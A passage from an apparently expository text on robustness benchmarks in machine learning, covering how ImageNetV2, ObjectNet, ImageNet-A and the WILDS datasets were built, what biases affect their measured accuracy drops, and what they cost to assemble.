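The slope is Recht and colleagues' main evidence against overfitting to the old test set. If recent models scored high because they were tuned to those images, they should have lost more accuracy on the new set than older models did. Instead, each extra point on the old set went with 1.11 points on the new one. They point out that this does not rule out every kind of overfitting, because overfitting that lowered every model's new score by the same amount would leave the slope unchanged.

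They also offer a simple model of why a harder test might preserve the ranking. Give every image a difficulty $\tau$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and give every classifier a skill $s$. Suppose the classifier gets an image right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its accuracy on the whole set is then

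$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

A test set with a higher average difficulty $\mu$ lowers every score, but the classifier with more skill still scores higher. This depends on the assumption that all classifiers find the same images hard. Recht and colleagues present this account only as an illustration, and it does not explain what made the new images harder.

### How noisy votes can make a test set harder

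Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that matching selection frequencies failed to prevent a difference in difficulty, because ten votes give only a rough estimate of how readily people in general would select a picture.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose every picture is either clear, so that each worker ticks it with 90% probability, or ambiguous, so that each worker ticks it with 50% probability. Of 1,000 ImageNet images, 800 are clear, because ImageNet's builders have already filtered them. Of 1,000 raw Flickr candidates, only 200 are clear. Ten workers vote on each picture. These are the numbers that one would expect to receive exactly eight ticks:

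| | ImageNet | Flickr candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures with eight ticks | 155 | 39 |
| Ambiguous pictures with eight ticks | 9 | 35 |
| Share that are clear | 95% | 52% |

An ambiguous picture is fairly unlikely to get eight ticks, but Flickr has so many of them that plenty do. Matching an eight-tick ImageNet image with an eight-tick Flickr picture therefore often replaces a clear picture with an ambiguous one. If the builders do this for every number of ticks, the two sets have the same distribution of ticks, but only 65% of the new set is clear instead of 80%.

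A model that is right on 90% of clear pictures and 40% of ambiguous ones would score 80% on the ImageNet images and about 73% on the new set. Its accuracy would seem to have dropped by seven points, although it is as accurate on each kind of picture as before.

Engstrom and colleagues work out a smoother version, in which the true selection frequency $s$ can take any value between 0 and 1. They assume that it follows a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ among Flickr candidates, and one with $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$ in ImageNet. With $n$ workers per picture, the matched set is a mixture of the two:

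$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

If $\alpha=\beta=2$, ten workers give a set that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like unfiltered Flickr. Forty workers raise the ImageNet share to 91%, but no finite number of workers removes the bias completely.

Checking the original votes can't reveal this bias, because the builders used those same votes to do the matching. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to flipping two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and one fair. If someone flips every coin ten times and, from the fair pile, keeps only the coins that landed heads each time, those coins have the same record as the rigged ones, and only new flips would show the difference.

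So they collected new votes from 40 workers per picture. Validation images now averaged 85.2% and ImageNetV2 images 80.7%, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Both averages probably rose because the new study accepted only workers with good records and changed the mix of pictures in each grid. But the workers could not tell which set a picture came from, so these changes are unlikely to explain why ImageNetV2 went from two points above the validation set to more than four below it.

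Engstrom and colleagues found a similar result when they split the original votes in two. They matched pictures using five votes each and checked them against the remaining votes, and the first five overstated selection frequency by 2 to 3 points. Matching with five votes instead of ten also increased the models' accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noisy votes caused part of the drop.

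### What remains of the drop

The next step was to estimate how models would score on ImageNetV2 if its pictures had the same true selection frequencies as the validation set. Engstrom and colleagues did this in three ways:

- **Reweighting by the new votes.** Pictures with many ticks count for more, until the two sets match. This reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes are still a noisy measurement, however, so some of the bias remains.
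- **The jackknife.** This standard statistical method leaves out one worker at a time, sees how the estimate changes, and uses that to correct for having too few workers. It gave 4.6 points.
- **A fitted model of the true frequencies.** This treats the votes as noisy readings of smooth underlying curves, and gave 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5 either way.

Most people quote the last figure, which depends most on the assumptions. Still, all three methods leave less than half of the original drop. Even 3.6 may be too high, because some workers tick more readily than others whatever the picture, and the calculation ignores this noise.

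The correction also lowers the slope from 1.13 to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09, so it is no longer clear that later models lose less accuracy than earlier ones. Since they don't lose more either, there is still no sign that years of tuning made progress on ImageNet illusory.

The drop is real. Models get these 10,000 pictures wrong more often, while careful human labelers score about the same on both sets. The correction changes the explanation, which is now that ImageNetV2 contains more pictures that a hurried crowd worker passes over, and models are much worse at those. This rules out the more alarming claim that models lose 12 points on pictures just like the ones they had already seen. The set is still useful for comparing models, since they are all tested on the same pictures.

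### ObjectNet puts household objects in unusual positions

ImageNetV2 shares another bias with ImageNet because both use photographs from Flickr. People post photographs there because they want others to see them, so a chair usually stands upright in a tidy room. A model can learn to rely on the room and the angle as well as the chair. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) instead paid Mechanical Turk workers to take new photographs at home.

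For each picture, a worker chose an object they owned from a list of ten. The software then randomly picked one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. The software described the object in a few words and almost never showed an example, because that would have encouraged workers to look for a typical-looking object. An animated box on the phone's screen turned to show the required position and stayed over the camera view while the worker lined up the object. Workers could usually get within about 20 degrees of that position.

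The list of objects began with 420 household items. Barbu and colleagues dropped 55 that were impractical, such as beds (too heavy to move) and fire alarms (unsafe to handle), and another 52 because too few people owned them. That left 313 classes, for which 50,000 photographs passed checking. Only 113 of the classes are also in ImageNet, so a model trained on ImageNet can be scored only on the 18,574 photographs of those classes.

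Six networks, from AlexNet to the best of 2018, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet images of the same classes. ResNet-152 got 29% right. Seven people scored about 95%, although they had the more forgiving task of saying which objects were in the scene.

Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the random rooms, angles and rotations. For each class, they ranked the settings from best to worst by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged over classes. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points each for rooms and camera angles, and about 20 for rotations. When they kept only the better settings, accuracy returned most of the way to its ImageNet level.

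This evidence is weaker than it looks, for much the same reason that matching by votes went wrong. Each class has only about 40 photographs per room, so chance alone would produce a gap of roughly ten points between the best and worst of the four rooms. Because the rooms are ranked separately for each class, averaging across classes doesn't remove that gap. Keeping the better settings therefore selects photographs that happened to be classified correctly as well as ones that are easy. Position and background very probably do matter, but less than these gaps suggest.

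In a second experiment, Barbu and colleagues tested whether unfamiliarity with the new style of picture alone explained the gap in accuracy. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet photographs and tested it on others. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with 8 training photographs per class and to 50% with 64, but a large gap remained. Retraining only the last layer is a mild test, however, because it doesn't change the features that the rest of the network extracts.

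### Borji's reanalysis of ObjectNet

Many ObjectNet photographs show several objects, while ImageNet photographs more often show one object close up. A model that answers "table" for a picture of a banana on a table might be giving a reasonable answer. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) drew a box around the labeled object in all 18,574 photographs and gave six networks only the part inside the box.

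Cropping the ObjectNet photographs raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points in Borji's tests, and from 27% to 70% for bananas. But the networks scored lower on whole photographs than they had in the original tests, perhaps because Barbu and colleagues had averaged predictions over several altered copies of each picture. Accuracy on the cropped photographs was therefore only 10 to 15 points above the originally published scores. Borji estimated that even a gain of 30 points on the best published result would leave a gap of at least 15 points between ObjectNet and ImageNet. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), the longer version of the paper, also concludes that models do much worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

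Cropping gives the models help they would not have in real use, because someone who already knew the answer drew each box. The crop also makes the object larger, so the gain does not come only from removing other objects. Borji compared cropped ObjectNet pictures with uncropped ImageNet ones, and cropping would probably have made the ImageNet pictures easier too.

The labels were a smaller issue. While drawing the boxes, Borji noticed some plainly wrong labels, including a "pillow" and a "skirt", and some easily confused pairs of classes, such as bath towels and hand towels. Other objects were nearly impossible to recognize because of dim light or a hand in the way. Borji gives examples but no count, so we can't tell from this work how many points of accuracy were lost to these problems. They would have to affect a large share of the photographs to account for the remaining gap.

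### ImageNet-A keeps the pictures that ResNet-50 gets wrong

Adversarial filtering is a more direct way to make a test difficult than photographing objects at random angles. It means collecting many pictures and discarding those a model classifies correctly. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) used it to build ImageNet-A. The dataset has 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 of ImageNet's classes. They chose classes for which a mistake would be embarrassing, so they avoided pairs such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

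The pictures came from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, a site where people post and identify wildlife. Hendrycks and colleagues ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture. They discarded the picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Some mistakes were very common, such as classifying a Persian cat as a lynx, so they kept at most 15 pictures of each mistake. Finally, graduate students selected clear photographs that showed only one of the classes.

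The group started with 81,413 dragonfly photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated mistakes left 1,452, and the students chose 80. The filter discarded 89% of the photographs because ResNet-50 did well enough on them. The model's score on ImageNet-A is close to zero by design, so it is a poor guide to how often the model would fail on unselected photographs of dragonflies.

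What the filter does not guarantee is that other networks will fail on the same pictures, and they did.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8 |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-50, first trained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K | 11.4 |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4 |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2 |

These networks usually score at least 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. The newly trained ResNet-50's score of 2.2% is the most informative result. This network was not one of the two used in the filter, so it should have got many of the pictures right if the original mistakes had been bad luck. Its low score shows that networks of this kind share weaknesses. Heat maps suggest that some of these come from associating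 hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels.

### The knee

Taori and colleagues plotted many models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ImageNet. On most of their natural test sets, the points lie close to a straight line, but on ImageNet-A they bend sharply at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the same as random guessing among 200 classes. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet goes with at least eight more on ImageNet-A, compared with about one on ImageNetV2.

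The filter explains this pattern. Suppose two networks each classify 76% of pictures correctly, and a test set contains only pictures that the first gets wrong. The first network scores 0% on it, while the second would score about 76% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, even though the two are equally accurate overall. A score on a filtered set therefore depends partly on how much a model resembles the one used to filter it.

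Weaker networks of the same period tend to make the same mistakes as ResNet-50 and more, so their accuracy stays near zero. A better network corrects some of those mistakes, and its accuracy rises quickly because the set contains only images that ResNet-50 got wrong. If Hendrycks and colleagues had filtered with a different network, the bend would probably have appeared elsewhere.

Swag, a multiple-choice test of common sense about everyday situations, was also filtered against existing models. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new language model, BERT, scored 86%. Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering can produce tests that are hard only for the models that existed at the time. ImageNet-A is good evidence that networks from around 2019 shared serious weaknesses, but it overstates how large the early gap was and how fast models have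 improved since.

### Drawings, and the images that cropping can't rescue

ImageNet's builders told workers to leave out drawings and paintings, but two later test sets consist mostly of such images. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions, such as paintings, sculptures and toys, of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 classes. A sketched dog has no fur texture or natural color and usually no background, but people still recognize it easily. These sets therefore show how much a model depends on such cues.

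On both sets, Taori and colleagues found that models trained on extra data did best relative to their ordinary accuracy. The largest advantage on ImageNet-R was 29 points, but some models trained on extra data had no advantage. The extra data may include drawings, in which case sketches would not be new to the model.

Borji's result with cropped photographs raised the possibility that models can often recognize an object but misclassify it because they rely on the wrong part of the picture. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), by Taesiri and colleagues, tested this on a large scale by zooming in on many parts of each image. For about 99% of ImageNet's validation images, at least one view led a network to predict the official label.

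That figure is an upper limit on what better framing could achieve, because the study counted an image as correct if any one of many views succeeded, while a model in use would have to choose the right view without knowing the answer. Some successes must be luck, especially for dogs, where a network might name several breeds as the view changes. Still, the study shows that many errors on whole images are failures to pick out the right region, since the network could recognize the object once it filled the frame.

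Taesiri and colleagues then pooled images from ImageNet and several of its offshoots, and kept about 11,000 that the networks still got wrong under every view. This is a stricter form of adversarial filtering, and it selects mislabeled images as well as hard ones, so students at Auburn University and the University of Alberta helped clean the labels.

### What the pictures cost

ImageNet-C's 3.75 million images cost almost nothing beyond computing time, because the labels already existed. For a test set of new photographs, people have to take or find the images, and more people have to check them. The pay rates in the papers can be used to estimate roughly what two of these sets cost.

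| | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures gathered | 208,145 | 95,824 |
| Pictures kept | 10,000 (main version) | 50,000 |
| Pay | 10 cents per grid | about $10 an hour |
| Estimated total pay | $5,000 | $24,000 |
| Pay per picture kept | 50 cents | 48 cents |

For ImageNetV2, each grid held at most 42 new pictures, so the candidates filled about 5,000 grids, and ten workers judged each grid. For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues estimated that each object took about a minute and a half, which comes to about 2,400 hours for all the photographs. Neither total includes Amazon's fees or the researchers' own time, and the ObjectNet figure assumes that workers were also paid for photographs that were later rejected.

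The two sets cost nearly the same per picture for different reasons. Workers can check an existing photograph quickly, but Recht and colleagues needed about 20 candidates for each one they kept. Taking new photographs for ObjectNet was slower, but about half of them were usable. ObjectNet is more expensive for testing an ImageNet model because only 18,574 of its pictures belong to classes it shares with ImageNet, which brings the cost to about $1.30 for each of those pictures.

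Paid workers took ObjectNet's pictures, and somebody had to look at every one to find those that should be rejected. Nearly a quarter of all submissions were photographs of a screen, from workers who didn't have the object and found a picture of one instead. Another 20% came from places where many workers shared the same rooms, which would have filled the set with repeated backgrounds. About 10% were taken in the wrong room or showed a face or other private information.

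Pay rates leave out much of the work on the other sets. The ImageNetV2 team reviewed every image themselves and replaced the bad ones in 33 rounds, although most rounds changed only a few images. They also compared each candidate with its nearest neighbors under three measures of similarity, to catch near-copies of ImageNet images. For ImageNet-A, graduate students memorized the classes and spent several months choosing images. Hendrycks and colleagues say they could have picked hundreds more dragonfly images with more time.

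Checking a finished test set can cost more than collecting its original votes. Engstrom and colleagues showed 1,000 grids to 40 workers each and paid 20 or 23 cents per grid (their paper gives both figures), for a total of $8,000 or $9,200. The original ImageNetV2 votes cost an estimated $5,000. If Recht and colleagues had used 40 workers from the start, at their own rate of pay, the votes would have cost about $20,000, and most of the bias would probably not have arisen.

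The budget also limits what a test set can measure. ImageNetV2 has only ten pictures per class, too few to score a single class reliably. If a model classifies seven of the ten barbershop pictures correctly, its true accuracy on barbershops might be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A company that cares about one kind of object would need to collect many more pictures of it.

ObjectNet's license also restricts how the dataset can be used. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the license allows free use on two conditions. Nobody may use the photographs to tune the parameters of any model, and anyone who posts one online must keep its one-pixel red border. The first condition protects the set from becoming training data, but it also makes it unclear whether some legitimate experiments are allowed. For example, methods that adapt a network to unlabeled test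 images change some of its internal numbers, and it is debatable whether those count as parameters.

The red border around each ObjectNet picture is meant to reveal whether the picture has leaked into a training set. Testers have to remove it before running a model. Anyone who suspects a leak can look for the border or run a reverse image search. The border only helps if the training set is open to inspection and its makers did not crop the pictures.

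## How WILDS turns real data into tests of shift

ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet test only whether a model can name objects in photographs. For WILDS, Koh and colleagues used data that people had already gathered for practical purposes, such as finding tumors or monitoring wildlife, along with a record of where each example came from.

### A mixture of domains

Every example in WILDS has an input $x$, a label $y$ and a domain $d$, such as the hospital that supplied it. Each domain has its own distribution $P_d$, and the training and test data mix these distributions in different proportions:

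$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

The weight $q_d$ is the share of examples from domain $d$. The distributions $P_d$ are the same in both formulas, so the shift is only a change in the weights.

In **domain generalization**, none of the test domains appear in the training data. A tumor detector, for example, has to work at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. The usual score is average accuracy on the test data.

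In **subpopulation shift**, every test domain also appears in the training data, though perhaps rarely. The usual score is accuracy on the worst domain, because an average can hide failure on a small group. Suppose 2% of comments mention a minority religion, and a toxicity filter classifies only 50% of these correctly but 95% of the rest. Its average accuracy is still about 94%.

Some of the datasets combine the two settings. FMoW, a set of satellite images, tests models on later years than they trained on and scores them by their accuracy in the region of the world where they do worst.

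A fixed set of domains can't represent data that change in response to the model. For example, fraudsters change their methods when a bank installs a fraud detector. Koh and colleagues leave such feedback loops out of WILDS.

| Dataset | Input | Prediction | Domain | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Photo from an automatic wildlife camera | Species | Camera | 203,029 | Macro F1 |
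| Camelyon17 | Patch of a tissue slide | Tumor or not | Hospital | 455,954 | Average accuracy |
| RxRx1 | Microscope image of cells | Which of 1,139 genetic treatments | Experimental batch | 125,510 | Average accuracy |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecule | Results of 128 lab tests | Molecular scaffold | 437,929 | Average precision |
| GlobalWheat | Photo of a wheat field | Boxes around wheat heads | Place, time and sensor | 6,515 | Accuracy averaged over domains |
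| CivilComments | Online comment | Toxic or not | Identity mentioned | 448,000 | Worst-group accuracy |
| FMoW | Satellite image | Land use, 62 types | Year and region | 141,696 | Worst-region accuracy |
| PovertyMap | Satellite image | Household wealth | Country, urban or rural | 19,669 | Lower of urban and rural correlation |
| Amazon | Product review | Star rating | Reviewer | 539,502 | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
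| Py150 | Python code | Next word or symbol | Code repository | 150,000 files | Accuracy on class and method names |

The datasets from iWildCam to GlobalWheat are domain generalization, CivilComments is subpopulation shift, and the last four are hybrids.

The scores reflect how people would use each model. Programmers mostly want autocomplete for the names of classes and methods, so Py150's score leaves out punctuation, which any model gets right. Ecologists care most about rare species, so iWildCam uses macro F1. For each species, this combines precision $P$ (the fraction of the model's sightings that are real) and recall $R$ (the fraction of real sightings it finds) into $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. It then averages over species, with empty frames treated as one more class, so ocelots count as much as the empty frames that make up about a third of the photos.

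### Camelyon17: fifty slides from five hospitals

The tumor data come from a competition on breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Its organizers collected 1,000 whole-slide images (microscope scans of entire tissue sections) from five hospitals in the Netherlands. WILDS uses the 50 images, ten per hospital, on which pathologists outlined the tumors.

A scan measures roughly 10,000 by 20,000 pixels, too large for an ordinary image network. Koh and colleagues shrank each scan to a quarter of its width and height and cut it into patches of 96 by 96 pixels, starting a new patch every 32 pixels. They labeled a patch as tumor if any of its central 32 by 32 pixels lay inside a pathologist's outline of a tumor, and as normal if none did and at least 20% of the center was normal tissue. They discarded the remaining patches, which were mostly background, and sampled as many normal patches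 as tumor patches, so that random guessing is 50% accurate.

| Split | Source | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 slides from hospitals 1 to 3 | 302,436 |
| ID validation | The same 30 slides | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | 10 slides from hospital 4 | 34,904 |
| OOD test | 10 slides from hospital 5 | 85,054 |

WILDS tests on hospital 5 because its tissue patches looked the most distinctive. Most of the variation between the hospitals comes from how they stain the tissue.

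The dataset is effectively smaller than its patch count suggests. All 85,054 test patches come from ten slides at one hospital, and patches from the same slide share a patient and a stain. The ID validation patches come from the same slides as the training patches, and neighboring patches share two-thirds of their pixels. The ID score therefore probably overstates how well a model would do on a new patient at one of the training hospitals.

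Koh and colleagues trained the same network ten times with different random seeds. Its average accuracy was 93.2% on the ID patches, 84.9% at hospital 4 and 70.3% at hospital 5. The standard deviation across runs was 3.1 points at hospital 4 and 6.4 at hospital 5. Some runs did well at every hospital, but researchers could not reliably identify them from the training and validation data. The WILDS leaderboard therefore requires ten runs for Camelyon17 results instead of the usual three.

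The choice of test hospital matters as much as the seed. If hospital 4 had been the test hospital, the gap would have been about 8 points instead of 23. However, hospital 4's score has an unfair advantage because its patches were also used to decide when to stop training.

### FMoW: five regions and sixteen years

Functional Map of the World, the source of the FMoW dataset in WILDS, has over a million satellite images from more than 200 countries, taken between 2002 and 2018. The labels give the purpose of the building or land, such as shopping mall, road bridge or school. WILDS starts from the 523,846 ordinary color images, shrinks them to 224 by 224 pixels and splits them by date.

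| Split | Years | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2002–2013 | 76,863 |
| ID validation | 2002–2013 | 11,483 |
| ID test | 2002–2013 | 11,327 |
| OOD validation | 2013–2016 | 19,915 |
| OOD test | 2016–2018 | 22,108 |

The training, validation and test images come from different locations, so a model can't score well by memorizing particular buildings. The five splits together use 27% of the color images.

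Average accuracy falls from 59.7% on the earlier years to 53.0% on the later ones. The breakdown by region is more striking.

| Region | Accuracy before 2013 (%) | Accuracy from 2016 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 |

The model's failure in Africa shows up only when the test combines region and year. Testing on regions alone would have shown no problem there, and testing on years alone would have shown a drop of 7 points. Africa has few training images, but so does Oceania, where accuracy held up much better. Koh and colleagues suggest that African infrastructure differs more from that of regions with plenty of data and may have changed faster. They also found that Africa has an unusual mix of land uses, with fewer recreational facilities and more single homes, but that alone does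 not explain why the model did so well there before 2013.

### What the labels took

Some labels in WILDS come with the data. Amazon reviewers supply star ratings, and the next word of a program is already in the file. For CivilComments, however, at least ten crowd workers judged whether each comment was toxic and the majority decided its label, which took about 4.5 million judgments in total.

Other labels needed laboratories or fieldwork. The company Recursion made RxRx1 by running the same experiment 51 times, using four 384-well plates each time. Nobody had to label the images by hand, because the lab knew which treatment it had put in each well, but every new domain required another full experiment. Sixteen research institutes in 12 countries contributed to GlobalWheat, which has 275,187 wheat heads marked with bounding boxes, about 42 per photo.

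PovertyMap's labels come from household surveys in 23 African countries. These surveys are so expensive that most African countries go at least four years between them, which is why people want to estimate wealth from satellite images. To protect privacy, the survey program moves each recorded location by up to 2 kilometers in towns and 10 kilometers in the countryside, so an image may not be centered on the surveyed village.

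Expert labels are not always consistent. When a wildlife camera takes a burst of photos, some ecologists label every frame with the animal's name, even those taken after it has left, while others label each frame separately. This inconsistency limits the score a model can reach but affects both ID and OOD photos.

The difficulty of adding a domain helps explain why the number of domains varies so much between datasets. Py150 has 8,421 code repositories, each free to copy, while Camelyon17 has five hospitals. Cutting more patches from a slide that a pathologist has already annotated takes little work, but adding a hospital requires more slides, more of a pathologist's time and permission to share patients' data.

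### Harder data or shifted data?

A model's accuracy can fall on new data even if the shift does no harm, simply because the new data are harder. Let $A(P,Q)$ be the accuracy of a model that trained on distribution $P$ when it is tested on $Q$. The usual gap between ID and OOD accuracy then has two parts:

$$A(P,P) - A(P,Q) = \underbrace{A(P,P) - A(Q,Q)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{A(Q,Q) - A(P,Q)}_{\text{shift}}$$

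If the test domains are harder than the training domains, part of the drop in performance would remain even if the model had trained on the test domains. Only the rest of the drop is due to the shift.

GlobalWheat's training photos come from Europe and its test photos from North America and Australia. Photos from some places are harder wherever the model trained, because farmers there plant wheat more densely and overlapping wheat heads are hard to tell apart. The standard model scored 77.1% on new European photos and 49.6% on half of the test photos, a gap of 27.5 points. Koh and colleagues then replaced some of the European training photos with the other half of the test photos, keeping the training set the same size. This model scored 63.3% on the same test photos. By this estimate, 13.8 points of the gap came from harder photos and 13.7 from the shift.

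How much of the error comes from the shift also varies from field to field. Accuracy on one set of photos from Arizona was only 34.7% even with similar photos in the training set, because the photos had strong contrast and leaves hid wheat heads. The shift barely affected accuracy on photos from Saskatoon, Canada, which was 77.1% without local training photos and 78.3% with them.

In principle, the best comparison is between a model trained on the training domains and one trained on the test domains, with both tested on the same data. This requires about as many labeled examples from the test domains as from the training domains, and none of the ten datasets has that many. WILDS therefore uses four substitute comparisons.

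| Comparison | ID model trains on | ID score comes from | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test domains | Test domains | None of the ten |
| Mixed-to-test | Training and test domains | Test domains | RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW, PovertyMap |
| Train-to-train | Training domains | Training domains | iWildCam, Camelyon17, Py150 |
| Average | Training data | All groups together | CivilComments, Amazon |
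| Random split | Random sample of all data | Another random sample | OGB-MolPCBA |

Mixed-to-test, the method used in the wheat experiment, also keeps the test data fixed. It may underestimate how much the shift lowers performance, because the mixed model has to fit both kinds of data and is trained on fewer examples from the test domains than a model trained only on those domains would be.

The train-to-train comparison is the easiest, since one model provides both scores, but it does not separate the effect of shift from differences in how hard the splits are. Koh and colleagues defend it for iWildCam and Py150 by arguing that they assigned many cameras and repositories to the splits at random, which should make the splits about equally hard. This holds only roughly for iWildCam. The model's macro F1 was 37.4 on the 32 validation cameras and 31.0 on the 48 test cameras, although it had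 not been trained on images from any of them. One reason for the gap is that macro F1 averages only over the species present in each split.

For Camelyon17, the WILDS paper also reports a small mixed-to-test comparison, in which one of the test hospital's ten slides was moved into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. By this measure, the shift lowers accuracy by about 12 points, roughly half of the official gap. This is probably an underestimate, because one slide is a very small sample of a hospital.

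The random split pools all the molecules before dividing them, so its test set differs from the official one and may be easier or harder. Many of its test molecules also have scaffolds that are missing from its training set, so the comparison is not purely in-distribution.

### The gaps

These are the official results from 2021 for standard training. PovertyMap's scores are correlations, and the others are on a scale of 0 to 100.

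| Dataset | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

The gaps can't be ranked because they are based on different metrics and comparisons. On iWildCam, for example, average accuracy fell by 4 points, from 75.7% to 71.6%, while macro F1 fell by 16 points.

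The figures for CivilComments and Amazon need the most care, because their "ID" score is an average over the test data and their "OOD" score covers only a part of the same data where the model does poorly. Some of that difference would exist without any shift. The test has 75 reviews from each Amazon reviewer, so measured accuracy would fall well below average for some reviewers by chance. Koh and colleagues calculate that if the model were equally accurate for everyone, measured accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile would still be only 65.4%. Chance therefore accounts for 6.5 points of the 18.1-point difference between Amazon's two scores. Accuracy may also be lower for some reviewers because their text gives little clue to their rating.

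Chance matters less for CivilComments, where the smallest test group has 520 comments. But toxic comments are a minority of the data, and the standard model is worse at recognizing them in general, whichever identity they mention. This accounts for much of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. Giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight in training, with no information about identities, raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2%.

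### The datasets that did not get in

A dataset had to meet three conditions to enter WILDS. Its split had to resemble a real use, its training data had to make it possible to learn to handle the shift, and the shift had to lower a standard model's score substantially. Koh and colleagues also describe several datasets they tried and left out.

One dataset consists of records of New York City police stops on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Of those stopped, Black pedestrians were one-fifth as likely as white pedestrians to have one. The researchers oppose the stop-and-frisk policy and used the records only to study how models behave. A model had to predict from the officer's form whether the person was armed. When its threshold was set to find 60% of all weapons, 36% of the white pedestrians it flagged had a weapon, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged.

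Subpopulation shift does not explain this gap. The model did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians even though they made up more than 90% of the stops, which gave it plenty of data on them. In a test-to-test comparison, a model trained only on stops of Black pedestrians did no better on them, at 13.1%. The forms probably contain less information about who is armed for some groups than for others, possibly because of biased policing, and no method for handling shift could fix that.

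In one driving dataset, models had to identify which kinds of object, such as buses or traffic lights, appear in an image. Accuracy fell by only one point from New York to California, and was higher on images not taken in daytime than on the usual mix. Other researchers had found that models perform worse at night on the same dataset when they have to draw a box around each object or outline it. The harm from a shift therefore depends on the task as well as the data, since a car's tail lights are enough to show that a car is present but not exactly where its edges are.

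Shifts in reviews over time were also mild. Models trained on reviews up to 2013 scored at most 1.1 points lower on later Amazon reviews, and about 3 points lower on later Yelp reviews, than models trained on reviews from those later years. Changing the product category sometimes caused larger drops. A model trained on books, films, household goods and electronics scored 75.2% on clothing, while one trained on clothing scored 83.0%, but most other categories showed small gaps or none.

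The researchers left out ENCODE, a genomics dataset, for a different reason. They couldn't measure its shift reliably, though they did not conclude that the shift was harmless. ENCODE's task is to predict where a protein attaches to DNA in cell types missing from the training data. For a protein called MAX, average precision fell from 68.3 on familiar cell types to 45.0 on liver. A model trained on liver itself reached 57.6, so about 11 points of the fall came from liver being harder to predict and about 13 from the shift. That 13-point gap is larger than several in WILDS. But liver was just one unusual test case, and across random seeds, models that did better on the validation cells tended to do worse on liver. For another protein, a single model could not fit all the cell types even when it trained on them.

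WILDS includes only datasets where the shift caused a large drop in performance, so it can't be used to estimate how often real shifts do harm or how much they do on average. The rejected datasets show that mild shifts exist, but they are not a random sample either. Selection also took place within Camelyon17, where the test hospital was the one whose images looked most different. WILDS is better suited to testing whether a training method reduces the harm when a shift causes it.

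### Three methods that rarely beat standard training

ERM, the standard method, ignores the domain labels. Koh and colleagues compared it with three methods that use them.

Group DRO trains for the worst domain instead of the average example:

$$\min_f \max_{d} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

CORAL and IRM add a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, to the ordinary training loss. CORAL's penalty grows when the network's features have different averages or covariances in different domains. In Camelyon17, for example, this discourages features that merely reflect how a hospital stains its slides. IRM's penalty grows when the best mapping from features to labels differs between domains, as it would if a feature predicted tumors at one hospital but not at another.

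| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
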